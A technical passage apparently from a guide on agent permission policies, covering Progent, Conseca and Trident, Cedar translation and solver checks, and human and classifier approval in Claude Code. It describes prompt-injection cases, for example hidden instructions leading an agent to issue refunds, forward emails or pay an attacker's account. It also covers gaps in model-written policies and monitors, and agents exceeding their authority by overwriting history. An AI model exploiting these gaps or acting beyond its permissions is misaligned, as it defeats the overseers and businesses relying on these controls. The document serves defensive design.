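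On two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs and stopped every attack within its scope. That scope excludes attacks that break no data-flow rule and runs involving anything Tether can't trace, such as database queries. Separate file labels would be of little help to a customer-service agent, which has to read an order before answering questions about it.

Sometimes an agent has to share some private information while withholding the rest. In another demonstration by Palumbo and colleagues, a manager asks an assistant when an employee is free. The first draft mentions medical appointments, so FORGE blocks it and the assistant tries again with only the times. A label can't separate the times from the reasons the employee is busy, because both come from the same private conversations. The rule therefore uses a language model to check whether the reply gives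 reasons, and a cleverly worded reply could get past that check.

Rules that depend on earlier steps also need a reliable record of those steps. InfoQ reports that anyone running Dogwood themselves would need trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, with each client's history kept separate. The record of tool calls would contain customers' private data, so the company would have to decide how long to keep it.

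## Fitting permissions to each task

One customer asks the retailer's agent when a parcel will arrive, and another wants a refund for the broken $120 coffee grinder. The first request needs only the order lookup, while the second needs all three tools. A single policy that serves both has to allow refunds, so hidden instructions in a delivery note could get the agent to issue one while it answers the question about the parcel. A policy that allows only the lookup would prevent this, but it would also block the second customer's refund. The managers solved this problem by making customers confirm each refund with a click, but an agent with fifty tools can't ask for a click every time.

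*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) tested two fixed policies on an assistant that manages files and email. The first allowed everything except deletion. The assistant completed an average of 12.2 of 20 tasks, but the policy did nothing to stop it from obeying an email that told it to forward messages about security flaws. The second policy allowed no changes, and the assistant completed no tasks.

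A policy that suits one set of tasks may be useless for another. *ActGov* (2026) tested this on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks. An agent completed 77% of the tasks without a policy, 60% with a policy developed on AgentDyn, and 10% with a policy developed on another benchmark, AgentDojo. No attack succeeded under the AgentDojo policy, because it blocked most of what the agent tried to do.

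One way to fit permissions to each task is to write a new policy for every request. Writing them by hand would take too long, so several research groups have a language model write the policy and ordinary code enforce it.

### One policy per request

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, generates a policy once, before the agent starts work. The model that generates it receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and any other information the developers trust, such as the user's name and the list of email addresses. It never receives the text of emails or files, so instructions hidden there can't influence the policy.

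In one example, a user called Alice asks an assistant to answer urgent work emails. The model's policy, in simplified notation, is:

```
send_email     allowed if sender contains "alice"
               and recipient contains "@work.com"
               and subject contains "urgent"
delete_email   not allowed
```

The model also gives a reason for each rule so that a person can check it. According to the reason here, the recipient must be on the list of work addresses, but the rule accepts any address that contains "@work.com", including `eve@work.com.example.net`. The rule also blocks a reply with the subject "Server down", which is too strict. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to notice when a reason doesn't match its rule.

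The assistant completed an average of 12.0 of the 20 tasks with Conseca and 14.0 with no policy. Conseca stopped the assistant from forwarding security emails in every task except the one where the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The result is promising, but the test was very small, with one prototype and one malicious email.

Conseca limits what its policy writer can read, which provides protection but also causes the system's main limitation. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever a manager's email requests, the right permissions depend on an email that the policy writer can't read. The policy also stays fixed once the task begins.

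### Policies that change during a task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, which they revised in 2026, let the policy change while the agent works. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments. For the coffee grinder, the rules might be:

```
allow look_up_order  when order == "A1001"
allow issue_refund   when order == "A1001" and amount <= 120
allow send_email     when order == "A1001"
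```

As in Cedar, a ban overrides any permission, and Progent blocks a call that no rule allows. When Progent blocks a call, the agent normally receives a message that gives the reason and repeats the user's request, so it can try something else. A rule can also make Progent stop the agent or prompt the user to decide what to do.

A model drafts the first policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions. Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest, so the model reads nothing from an attacker at this stage. Later updates are riskier because they draw on tool results, where an attacker may have hidden instructions. After each tool call, a model first decides, without seeing the result, whether the permissions might need to change. If so, the model reads the result and drafts a new policy.

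A logic solver compares the draft policy with the current one. For each tool, it searches for arguments that the draft allows and the current policy blocks. If it finds none, the update is a narrowing and takes effect immediately. Otherwise the update is an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes other permissions. Lowering the refund limit from $120 to $60 is a narrowing. Adding order A1002 is an expansion because the solver can find a refund on A1002 that the current policy blocks.

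The paper follows one task, involving email and Slack, through five policies. The second policy adds tools, so it is an expansion and needs approval. The third limits Slack messages to one recipient, `alice`, and takes effect automatically. The permissions stay the same after that. In the fourth step, the agent tries to send an email, and Progent blocks it. The error message directs the agent back to the user's task, which it completes in the fifth step.

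Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, which means that the set of calls the agent may make can't grow without approval. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, then between approvals:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Each new policy allows the same calls as the previous one, or fewer. This holds even if an attacker fully controls what the model writes during an update, because the solver doesn't rely on the model's judgment.

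The guarantee offers little protection when the initial policy is too broad. In a banking example from the 2025 version, a user asks an agent to pay Apple but doesn't give the account number. The first policy therefore allows payments to anyone, and an update restricts them to Apple's account once the agent has looked it up. If the agent read an attacker's message first, the message could lead the model to restrict payments to the attacker's account instead. The solver would accept this update as a narrowing because the first policy already allowed payments to the attacker.

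People can add generic rules that apply to every task, such as a ban on deleting databases. Shi and colleagues state that the combined policy never allows more than the generic one, but their procedure guarantees this only for explicit bans. If the generic rules don't cover a tool call, the model-written policy applies and may allow it. A company that wants a firm limit therefore has to explicitly forbid everything beyond it.

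### Progent's results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. Hand-written rules allowed harmless tools that only read data, and the model wrote the rest. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9% without any hand-written rules. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Hand-written rules based on knowledge of which tools to trust reduced the rate to zero.

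Those headline results don't test monotonic confinement, because Progent approved every expansion automatically. The researchers chose this as a worst case, to represent a careless user. They also compared it with three other settings on AgentDojo:

| Setting | What happens to updates | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | The first policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
| Automatic denial | Narrowings apply, and Progent refuses expansions | Below 1.0% |
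| Automatic approval | All updates apply | 1.0% |
| Manual approval | A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The first policy alone accounts for about 96% of the reduction from 39.9% to 1.0%. Most of the protection on this benchmark therefore comes from rules that exist before the agent reads any untrusted text. Automatically approving policy updates still did better than keeping the first policy fixed, probably because updates that narrowed the policy removed permissions the first draft had granted too freely. It also let the agent complete more tasks.

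The zero for manual approval assumes an ideal reviewer, who never allows unrestricted payments and always recognises an attacker's address. Real reviewers make mistakes.

Only 6% of Progent's updates were expansions, but this is weak evidence that approvals would be rare in practice. *Trident*, which tested Progent as a rival system, found 1.27 approval requests per attacked AgentDojo run with GPT-4.1. A 6% share would produce only about 0.2 requests per run, because AgentDojo tasks take about 3.5 steps on average and Progent considers at most one update after each step. Different models or ways of counting may explain the gap.

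### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

AgentDojo suits policies written at the start, because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this. The tasks involve shopping, software projects and daily life, take about seven steps and give the agent about 33 tools. They also include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring every instruction it finds.

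On these tasks, the 2025 version of Progent kept the attack success rate below 2%, but the agent completed few tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the completion rate without attacks fell from 51.7% to 25.0%. With GPT-4o, it fell from 53.3% to 6.7%, which is too low for the agent to be useful even if it is safe. Li and colleagues found that the policy writer struggled to choose the right permissions from so many tools, and that its mistakes accumulated until Progent blocked nearly every useful tool. The revised version may do better.

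*Trident*'s own benchmark, ReplanInject, has 45 tasks, and in 43 of them part of the plan depends on untrusted content. The attacker's instructions sit inside that content. The results below are for GPT-4.1, with every approval request granted:

| | No defence | Progent | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | 82.5% | 76.3% | 68.0% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed under attack | 56.9% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
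| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 34.1% | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| ReplanInject tasks completed under attack | 20.2% | 35.4% | 54.2% |
| ReplanInject attacks that succeeded | 68.1% | 33.1% | 4.1% |
| Approval requests per attacked ReplanInject run | – | 2.09 | 0.91 |

On AgentDojo, Progent lowered the agent's task completion rate by about six points in normal use and raised it by seven under attack, since an agent that resists an attack is more likely to finish the user's task. Progent did much worse on ReplanInject, where attacks succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of runs across four models. Even a perfect reviewer would not have stopped them all, because in 5.8% to 11.9% of runs the attacker's call went through before any request had named the call's target, so the reviewer would have had nothing to reject.

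Trident's developers designed ReplanInject and ran the comparison, using Progent rules written for AgentDojo. That probably favours their system, but the comparison still exposes a real weakness, because Progent's updates read text that an attacker can write.

### An outer limit written before deployment

Trident divides the work between three models. One plans the task but never reads untrusted text directly. Another reads that text and answers narrow questions about it, such as whether an email contains an invoice, but can't call tools. The third writes policies and sees only trusted information. Ordinary code checks everything the three models produce.

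The policies come in layers. An administrator writes the root policy before deployment, and it applies to every task. In one example, a company's root policy lets the agent email colleagues and known vendors, and pay up to $5,000 to any of three vendors on file. A user then asks the agent to deal with a caterer's email forwarded by a colleague named Jane, and to pay from the team account.

From this request, the policy model writes a task ceiling, which sets the most the agent may do in this task without further permission. The ceiling allows one payment to a vendor on file, and emails to Jane and one vendor contact. The task policy, below the ceiling, determines what the agent may do at each moment. At the start, it allows no payment because the agent doesn't yet know which vendor to pay.

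The administrator has also prepared a template that permits one payment of up to $5,000 to an account the system will fill in later. When the agent looks up the caterer, ordinary code copies the account number from the vendor's record into the template. If the email claims that the caterer's bank details have changed, a payment to the new account fails because the number didn't come from the vendor's record. The attacker can at most influence which of the three known vendors receives money.

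A user can approve a single call that goes beyond the ceiling, or request a new rule for the rest of the task. Neither can go beyond the root policy, so the system still blocks a payment to an unknown account if the user approves it by mistake. Progent has no such limit unless someone writes the necessary bans.

However, the root policy contributed little to the measured results. When the developers replaced it with generic rules that allowed all reading and required a task rule or approval for every change, GPT-4.1 completed 52.5% of attacked ReplanInject tasks instead of 54.2%. When every request was granted, attacks succeeded in 5.8% of runs instead of 4.1%. Most of the protection seems to come from keeping untrusted text away from the planning and policy models. The root policy matters more when a user approves something disastrous, which a benchmark average hardly shows.

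Trident is also expensive. An AgentDojo run with GPT-4.1 cost 11.9 cents with Trident, 2.8 cents with Progent and 1.2 cents without a defence. The extra cost is easy to justify for an agent that pays invoices, but less so for one that tells customers when their parcels will arrive.

### Can a model be trusted to write the rules?

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes Progent and Conseca as "deterministic enforcement of non-deterministic policies". The engine applies a given rule the same way every time, but a model might have written a different rule if it had been run again. The paper calls Conseca's approach a paradox because it uses one language model to protect another from attacks that work on both.

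An attacker can't inject instructions into a model that never reads the attacker's text, so the paradox is weaker than it sounds. But developers have to choose the trusted information carefully. Conseca's prototype trusts file names, so an attacker could put instructions in the name of an attachment that the user then saves. Villa and colleagues make the stronger point that the agent itself does read untrusted text, so an attacker could lead it through a series of actions that Conseca allows individually but that do harm together. Trident's policies can limit the number and order of calls, which partly addresses this problem.

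They also warned that text in a tool's result could lead the policy writer in the earlier version of Progent to relax the rules. The solver in the revised version catches every such expansion of permissions, but that helps only if someone then rejects it.

A policy writer can also make mistakes when no one is attacking it. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to choose from 15 permissions for each of 100 office tasks. The model granted at least one unnecessary permission in 42% of the tasks and withheld a necessary one in 11%. A much smaller model, trained on 500 similar examples, granted too much in 23% and too little in 21%.

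Even so, choosing permissions for each task, even imperfectly, can be much better than giving a whole department one set. Noyan weighted each permission by its risk and measured how much of the weighted total each method removed. Fixed limits for each department removed 27.9%, and adding the small model's choices for each task raised this to 84.4%. Some of that reduction is harmful because it includes permissions that the task needed.

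The objection is partly right, because a model-written policy can be wrong and the engine will enforce the mistake consistently. But unlike a model-based guardrail's judgments, the initial policy is a short text written before the agent reads anything hostile, and a person or a program can inspect it. When a model translates a company's standing policy into code, staff can review the code once before launch. Nobody will review a separate policy for each of a thousand customers a day, so policies written for single tasks need a limit that people have already checked.

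### What each design fixes in advance

| System | Before deployment | When the request arrives | While the agent works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | The sources to trust and example policies | A model writes the whole policy | Nothing changes |
| Progent | Optional generic rules and the approval setting | A model writes the first policy | Narrowings apply automatically, and expansions need approval |
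| Trident | The root policy and templates | A model writes the ceiling and first task policy, and selects templates | Code fills in templates from trusted records, and users can approve exceptions within the root policy |

All three systems trust the person making the request. That is reasonable for an employee's assistant, but the retailer's agent takes requests from customers, some of whom are dishonest. A customer who asks for a refund on a five-year-old order would get a policy tailored to that refund. The retailer's hand-written refund rules must therefore remain the outer limit, and a policy for a single task may only narrow what they allow.

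With just three tools, the retailer can write these narrower policies by hand instead of using a model. It would write one for each kind of request and let customers choose with buttons on the order page. "Where is my parcel?" would allow only the order lookup, and "Request a refund" would also allow the email tool and a refund on that order. If a customer chose the first button and then asked for money back, the agent could point them to the second. This works as long as there are few enough buttons for customers to read.

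## Translating written policies into code and checking them

The retailer's refund rules are few enough to write by hand, but an airline or a hospital may have hundreds of lines of written policy. A language model can translate such a document into rules for staff to review. The main danger is a rule that runs without errors but differs from the policy's intended meaning.

### From a sentence to a rule

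Amazon's gateway includes a tool that translates English into Cedar policies. The tool has been generally available since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). An administrator might type that the user `refund-agent` may process refunds of less than $500. A model then drafts a policy in which the username becomes a condition on the login token, "process refunds" becomes the name of a tool, and the limit becomes `context.input.amount < 500`.

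As AWS explains, Cedar's validator then checks the draft against the schema generated from the tools' descriptions. It rejects a draft that names a tool that doesn't exist, uses a field the tool lacks, or compares an amount with text. A logic solver then checks for policies that allow everything, allow nothing or contain impossible conditions. Any errors go back to the model, which tries again. AWS reports that this loop makes the policies significantly more accurate but gives no figures.

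Mondl and Maisel, with their co-author John Brock, add a reviewer that checks whether the rules match the meaning of the prose. Their pipeline reads an agent's whole system prompt, its tool descriptions and any policy documents. Gemini 3 Pro drafts the rules, and Cedar's tools check them, with up to three retries. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then reviews the rules against the prose, and a second call to the same model checks its judgment. The reviewer can catch a valid rule that doesn't match the prose, but it can also miss one, especially if it misreads a sentence in the same way as the model that wrote the rule.

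The accuracy of the translation depends a lot on how the original policy is worded. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* warns against words such as "reasonable" and against conditions of the form "A or B and C". If a manager writes that the agent may refund items that are damaged or late and under $100, the $100 limit could apply to all refunds or only to those for late items. Both readings fit the schema, so the model may encode the wrong one. One of the guide's own sample conditions, that an email address contains `@example.com`, has the same loophole as Conseca's rule on work addresses.

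The tool can now also write rules about order and running totals, according to AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. A person has to review these rules more closely, because Cedar's automated analysis doesn't work on policies that contain them.

### Mistakes a solver can find

A program called Cedar Analysis converts policies into logical formulas, and a solver then searches for a request that would make a formula true. If the solver proves that no request can make a permission apply, the permission has no effect. The proof covers every possible request, unlike tests, which can try only some.

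AWS gives the example of a rule that allows refunds for customers whose tier is Gold *and* Platinum. No customer has two tiers, so the rule never allows a refund. Whoever wrote the rule probably meant "or". Under default deny, the system would refuse refunds to every customer the rule was meant to help.

Two rules that are sensible on their own can produce the wrong result when combined. For example, suppose one rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. The second rule covers every refund that the first permits, and a ban overrides a permission, so Gold customers get no refunds.

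The most useful check compares an old policy with a new one. Suppose the retailer gives a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 units, unless the product is a limited edition. Someone then changes the exception to "unless the product is a limited edition *and* the order exceeds 200 units". The extra condition looks stricter, but it narrows the exception, so the policy allows more:

| Order | Old policy | New policy |
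|---|---|---|
| 73 ordinary units | Allow | Allow |
| 73 limited-edition units | Refuse | Allow |
| 250 limited-edition units | Refuse | Refuse |

If old(r) and new(r) mean that each policy allows request r, the solver looks for a request that satisfies:

new(r) ∧ ¬old(r)

The new policy allows an order for 73 limited-edition units that the old policy denies, so the new policy is more permissive. If no such request existed, the edit would add no permissions. A reviewer who expected the edit to tighten the policy would see "more permissive" in the report and know something was wrong.

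When someone attaches a policy to the gateway, Amazon's tool analyses all the policies together and rejects the change if it finds a problem. Developers can turn this check off. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* includes a setting named `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS` in its sample command.

### What the solver cannot know

The solver can't check whether a rule is the one the managers wanted. If the model writes $1,000 instead of the policy's $100, the rule still allows some refunds, refuses others and creates no conflict, so the solver finds no flaw. AWS says its proofs identify translation errors, but they identify only those that cause a logical flaw.

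Automatic checks probably miss many translation errors. Text2NGAC, another translation system, produces policies in a format from the US standards institute NIST. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that the system's five automatic tests caught only 9.2% of the errors its developers planted in correct policies. Cedar Analysis is a different tool, so the figure doesn't apply to it, but the result is a good reason not to treat a report that finds no errors as proof of a correct translation.

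Comments in the rules that Mondl and Maisel published describe translation mistakes that could occur in valid Cedar code. The hospital policy says that the agent may mark an order as urgent only if the user asks, but an earlier version of the rule blocked urgent orders even when the user had asked. Another rule was supposed to allow access only for patient care, but it listed forbidden purposes instead, so an agent could get in by giving "research" or "audit" as its purpose.

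Two rules in the final version still conflict. One forbids the priority "stat" (immediate) unless the user asked for urgency, and the other forbids every priority except "stat". If a doctor orders a routine test, the rules block any priority the agent enters, although it can leave the field blank. An analysis that checks for rules blocking everything would miss this, because urgent orders still pass. The two rules also apply to different action names, which the system evaluates separately for the same call.

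Palumbo and colleagues, who translated airline and retail policies for FORGE, state that translation carries no formal guarantee. They recommend two checks. The coverage check tests whether each requirement in the prose has at least one rule, which catches forgotten clauses. The faithfulness check tests whether the prose justifies each rule, which catches invented conditions. If a check fails because the prose itself is flawed, the policy's owners have to decide what they meant.

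Mondl and Maisel's rules are well suited to these checks because each rule cites its source, and the files list the policy clauses they leave out. The rule requiring "stat" would fail the faithfulness check because it comes from program code and the written policy suggests the opposite. A rule that blocks any request for more than 50 records would also fail, because the policy says only to retrieve what is needed and doesn't mention 50. That limit led to 139 refusals in Mondl and Maisel's tests.

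The managers who own a policy may not be able to read Cedar. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* proposes back-translation, which turns each rule back into prose for comparison with the original policy. At the retailer, a manager would probably notice the sentence "Customers may claim refunds of up to $1,000." The model that writes this sentence should see only the rule, because otherwise it may repeat the original policy.

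Another approach is to specify what must never happen. In *ActGov*, a model drafts rules, and a solver searches for any situation that the rules allow but a separate safety statement forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. The retailer could state that no refund may exceed what the customer paid and have the solver check whether the rules ever allow one that does. This brings the proof closer to what the managers want, provided they state it. Administrators still confirm ActGov's rules before deployment.

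None of these checks covers the program that supplies facts to the rules. In the medical policy, a doctor must confirm that allergies were checked before the agent orders a drug. The Cedar rule reads a yes-or-no value, which the solver takes as given. Ordinary code sets that value to "yes" if an earlier message from the user contains a pattern such as "allergy", "checked" or "none". A doctor who writes "none" in answer to a different question could therefore satisfy the rule.

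### Why a block rate of 100% is not accuracy

Mondl and Maisel tested their rules on the 88-requirement medical policy from Hong and colleagues' study. They ran no new agents. They replayed recorded runs through Cedar and counted those in which the rules would have refused at least one call. The runs cover the three sets of tools in that study, and the results below are for runs in which the agent tried to change a medical record:

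| Tasks | Tools | Runs with a write | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Generic web requests | 89 | 89 |
| Ordinary | Typed tools | 84 | 79 |
| Ordinary | Typed tools with hand-written checks | 86 | 85 |
| Manipulative users | Generic web requests | 34 | 34 |
| Manipulative users | Typed tools | 33 | 33 |
| Manipulative users | Typed tools with hand-written checks | 32 | 32 |

The rules blocked 352 of 358 writing runs, which Mondl and Maisel present as a strong result. This count doesn't show whether the rules blocked the right writes, since a single rule forbidding every write would have blocked all 358. Most of the runs came from ordinary tasks, and nobody had labelled which writes were wrong.

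Two rules fired most often, 416 times each. Both allow a write only if the agent has restated the patient's record number and date of birth and the user has confirmed in the latest message. Hong and colleagues had a model play the user, so the recorded runs could in principle have met this condition. In six runs, all using typed tools on ordinary tasks, every write went through.

The runs with hand-written checks raise doubts about how well the replay recognised confirmations. According to comments in the Cedar files, Hong and colleagues' tools had their own confirmation step: one tool displayed the patient's details and the user replied "CONFIRM". Writes that succeeded in those runs should therefore already have had the user's consent, yet the Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs. The replay may have missed confirmations given through that tool, or counted attempts that the hand-written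 checks had already refused. Other rules may also have blocked the runs. The paper doesn't break down its rule counts by condition, so readers can't tell which explanation is correct.

The 89 out of 89 result is even less informative about the detailed rules. The agent made every change in those runs through one generic tool, and only the two confirmation rules name that tool, so the rules on allergies, doses and duplicate entries never applied. Because the policy permits everything it doesn't explicitly ban, a confirmed order made with this tool could have gone through without an allergy check.

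A replay can make a policy look stricter than it would be in practice, because a recorded agent can't respond to a refusal. A live agent could ask the doctor to confirm and then try again, but one of the translated rules might prevent that. The written policy requires the agent to stop and report any tool error, and the rule enforces this by blocking the next tool call. If the system counts a refusal as an error, the agent can't retry. Yet Hong and colleagues say enforcement didn't reduce completed tasks because agents retried after refusals.

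Mondl and Maisel also state that Cedar can't block a run that never attempts a write, but by their own totals, the rules blocked 94 of the 216 runs that only read records when agents used typed tools on ordinary tasks. Some of these refusals may have been correct, but a hospital would want to know how many were before it switched the rules on.

The researchers argue that their rules block more because they cover more of the policy than the 23 requirements that Hong and colleagues enforced by hand. But they don't count how many requirements their rules cover, and a high block rate doesn't prove broad coverage, since one overly strict rule can block every run. About a third of the refusals came from rules that a model had copied from Hong and colleagues' program code, not from the written policy. The study shows that a model can turn a long policy into valid, readable rules, but not that they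 are the right rules. It didn't measure false refusals or completed tasks.

### Testing before enforcement

The retailer can find many of these problems by testing its rules in four stages. False refusals look different at each one:

| Stage | What a false refusal looks like |
|---|---|
| Example requests | The expected answer is "allow", but the rules refuse |
| Replay of old records | The rules refuse a refund that staff were right to pay |
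| Log-only running | The log marks a good refund as one the rules would have blocked |
| Enforcement | The agent keeps retrying, staff get more referrals, or customers complain |

Before they see the code, the managers write example requests and the answers they expect. The examples should include values on both sides of every limit, such as refunds of $100 and $100.01 for a $100 limit, as well as requests involving another customer's order and an order with no date. Someone can then introduce errors into the rules, such as changing `<=` to `<`, and check whether any example fails. If none does, the set needs more examples.

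Tests that expect permission matter as well as tests that expect refusal, because a rule that refuses everything passes all of the latter. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a system that translates written policies into Rego and generates tests for them. Of the policies the system accepted, 95.3% compiled. The rules passed 98.9% of the tests that expected a refusal but only 82.2% of those that expected permission. Some of the failures may come from faulty tests, but the gap suggests that the rules wrongly refused requests more often than they wrongly permitted them. Automatically generated tests can also miss errors, because a model that misreads a sentence can put the same mistake into both the rule and its test.

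A new agent has no logs, but the retailer can test the rules by replaying refunds its staff have already paid. A program can turn each refund record into the request the agent would have made and check it against the rules. Someone then reads a sample of the cases where the rules and the staff's decisions differ, since the staff may have been wrong. Old records won't contain the click that confirms a refund on the website, so the confirmation rule would refuse every request. The retailer has to test that rule separately, or the replay results will be as hard to interpret as the medical ones.

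AWS lets a developer use log-only mode, which records decisions without enforcing them, for the whole engine or for one new rule while the others stay in force. Limiting it to the new rule is much safer, because putting the whole engine in log-only mode also stops enforcement of well-tested bans. If the retailer has no proven rules yet, its staff can decide whether to approve each refund during this stage.

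Amazon's gateway counts how often a log-only rule applied and how often it would have changed the decision. AWS correctly describes a sustained count of zero changes as the key sign that a rule won't block current traffic. But a ban that can never apply because of a mistake also produces zero, so the example requests are still needed to check that the ban works. The gateway also tests each log-only rule against only the active rules, so neither count will show whether two new rules interact badly.

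A would-be refusal in the log may overstate the problem, as in a replay, because the agent never receives the refusal and so has no chance to correct its call.

**Enforcement.** One setting switches the rule between log-only mode and enforcement. For the first few weeks of enforcement, staff should read each refusal alongside what the agent did next. A refusal followed by a corrected call is usually a success, while several identical refusals in a row suggest a condition the agent can't meet. Calls that the rule wrongly allows are much harder to notice, because customers rarely complain about a refund they shouldn't have received.

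### Leaving the policy in prose

A company can avoid translating a written policy into code by giving the policy to a second model and having it judge each case. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes a pipeline that turns design documents into prompts for such a model. It reports that large models were best at extracting the policies, while smaller ones could enforce them with carefully prepared prompts. A reviewer can check a prompt's text but not what a model will do with it in every case, so the paper's description of the resulting guardrails as "verifiable" applies only to the text.

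*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a system designed to stop a company's programmers from sharing passwords or customer data with a coding agent. A model reads each of the programmer's messages before the agent does and decides whether to allow it, block it or send it for review. The model follows a 106-line text file that somebody with no programming experience can edit. Improving the first draft of the file took about 15 minutes and ten added lines.

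The researchers ran the final test of 927 messages only once, after they had stopped changing the policy. PolicyGuard stopped 355 of the 368 messages it should have stopped (96.5%) and 17 of the 559 harmless ones (3.0%). Seven of these false alarms were general questions about procedures, such as how to replace an access key. Five of the 13 messages it missed mentioned a secret without including it, as in "use the prod key from vault".

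These are good results for a judgment that depends on context, but the messages were synthetic, and the researchers did not run dedicated tests with attackers who knew the policy. The results also depend heavily on the model. With the same policy file, three other models caught between 64.1% and 89.7% of the sensitive messages, with false-alarm rates from 1.8% to 14.7%. A company that changes the model therefore has to test the policy again, even if the policy is the same.

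Park and colleagues also put the same policy into JSON, a structured data format. Prose had a higher detection rate than JSON (96.5% against 92.7%) but also a higher false alarm rate (3.0% against 1.3%). These rates imply about 30 mistakes with prose and 34 with JSON. However, the paper reports an accuracy of only 90.7% for JSON, which would mean about 86 mistakes, and doesn't explain the difference. Park and colleagues conclude that prose works significantly better, but its advantage may therefore be much smaller than it appears.

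A model applied the policy in both formats, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer prose to rules that a program evaluates. PolicyGuard screened messages to an agent, not the agent's tool calls. If 1,000 customers asked for refunds above the limit and a model missed violations at PolicyGuard's rate, about 35 would get refunds. Code that correctly compared each amount with the limit would stop all of them. A typical PolicyGuard check took 0.67 seconds, far longer than a Cedar check takes.

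Prose is a better fit for the retailer's check on draft replies, which has to rely on a model anyway. Log-only running helps here too, because Amazon's gateway can record the confidence score that a guardrail gives each message without blocking any. After a few weeks, staff can label a sample of replies as acceptable or not and use the labels to choose the score above which the guardrail blocks a reply.

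## Human approval and changes after launch

When the agent requests a $120 refund for the broken coffee grinder, the refund tool waits for a member of staff to decide, because the amount is above $100. Asking a person is a third possible verdict, alongside allowing and refusing, and it suits decisions that depend on something no record contains, such as whether the damage in a photo looks real. It helps only if the person checks the request carefully. Most of the evidence on whether people do comes from coding agents, which have long asked their users to approve commands one by one.

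### Allow, ask and deny in a settings file

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads its permissions from settings files. A project's file might contain:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "deny":  ["Read(./.env)"]
  }
}
```

Bash is the tool that runs shell commands. Under these rules, the agent may run the project's tests without asking, must ask before it sends code to the shared repository, and may not open a file that often holds passwords. Anthropic explains that Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A ban therefore overrides any permission, as in Cedar.

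If no rule matches, Claude Code's manual mode requires the user's approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In an unattended run nobody can give that approval, so by default Claude Code denies any call that needs it.

Claude Code's rules can come from four files. A developer has one personal file for all projects and another for a single project, the team shares a third through version control, and the organisation deploys a fourth, called managed settings. If a setting takes a single value and the managed file conflicts with another, Claude Code uses the managed value. It combines lists of rules, however, so each file can add entries but can't remove another file's. A ban in any file overrides a permission in any other, so developers can make the organisation's policy stricter for themselves but can't lift its bans.

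Permissions in a project's shared file take effect only after the developer chooses to trust the folder, because a stranger may have written them. Bans in the same file apply immediately, since they can only restrict what the agent does.

### How often people say no

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

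Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a special environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, the model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode. The published totals imply this breakdown:

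| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

People stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Using both would have stopped only six more than the classifier alone. People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had none of their own work at stake, so developers may be more careful on their own computers. People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where 34 participants without a software background approved or refused every action in an agent's simulated day. They blocked 60% of the actions that went beyond the task. They faced only 18 decisions, described in plain language, and spent about eight seconds on each. The tasks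 are too different for a direct comparison, but fewer and clearer prompts probably help.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the files.

### What the classifier gets wrong

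Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve an action it should block, or tool results, which might contain injected instructions.

In the March version, a quick first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff. A second stage reasoned about the flagged calls and cut false alarms to 0.4%. But the two stages together missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its authority, compared with about 7% for the first stage alone. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent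 to overwrite the project's history.

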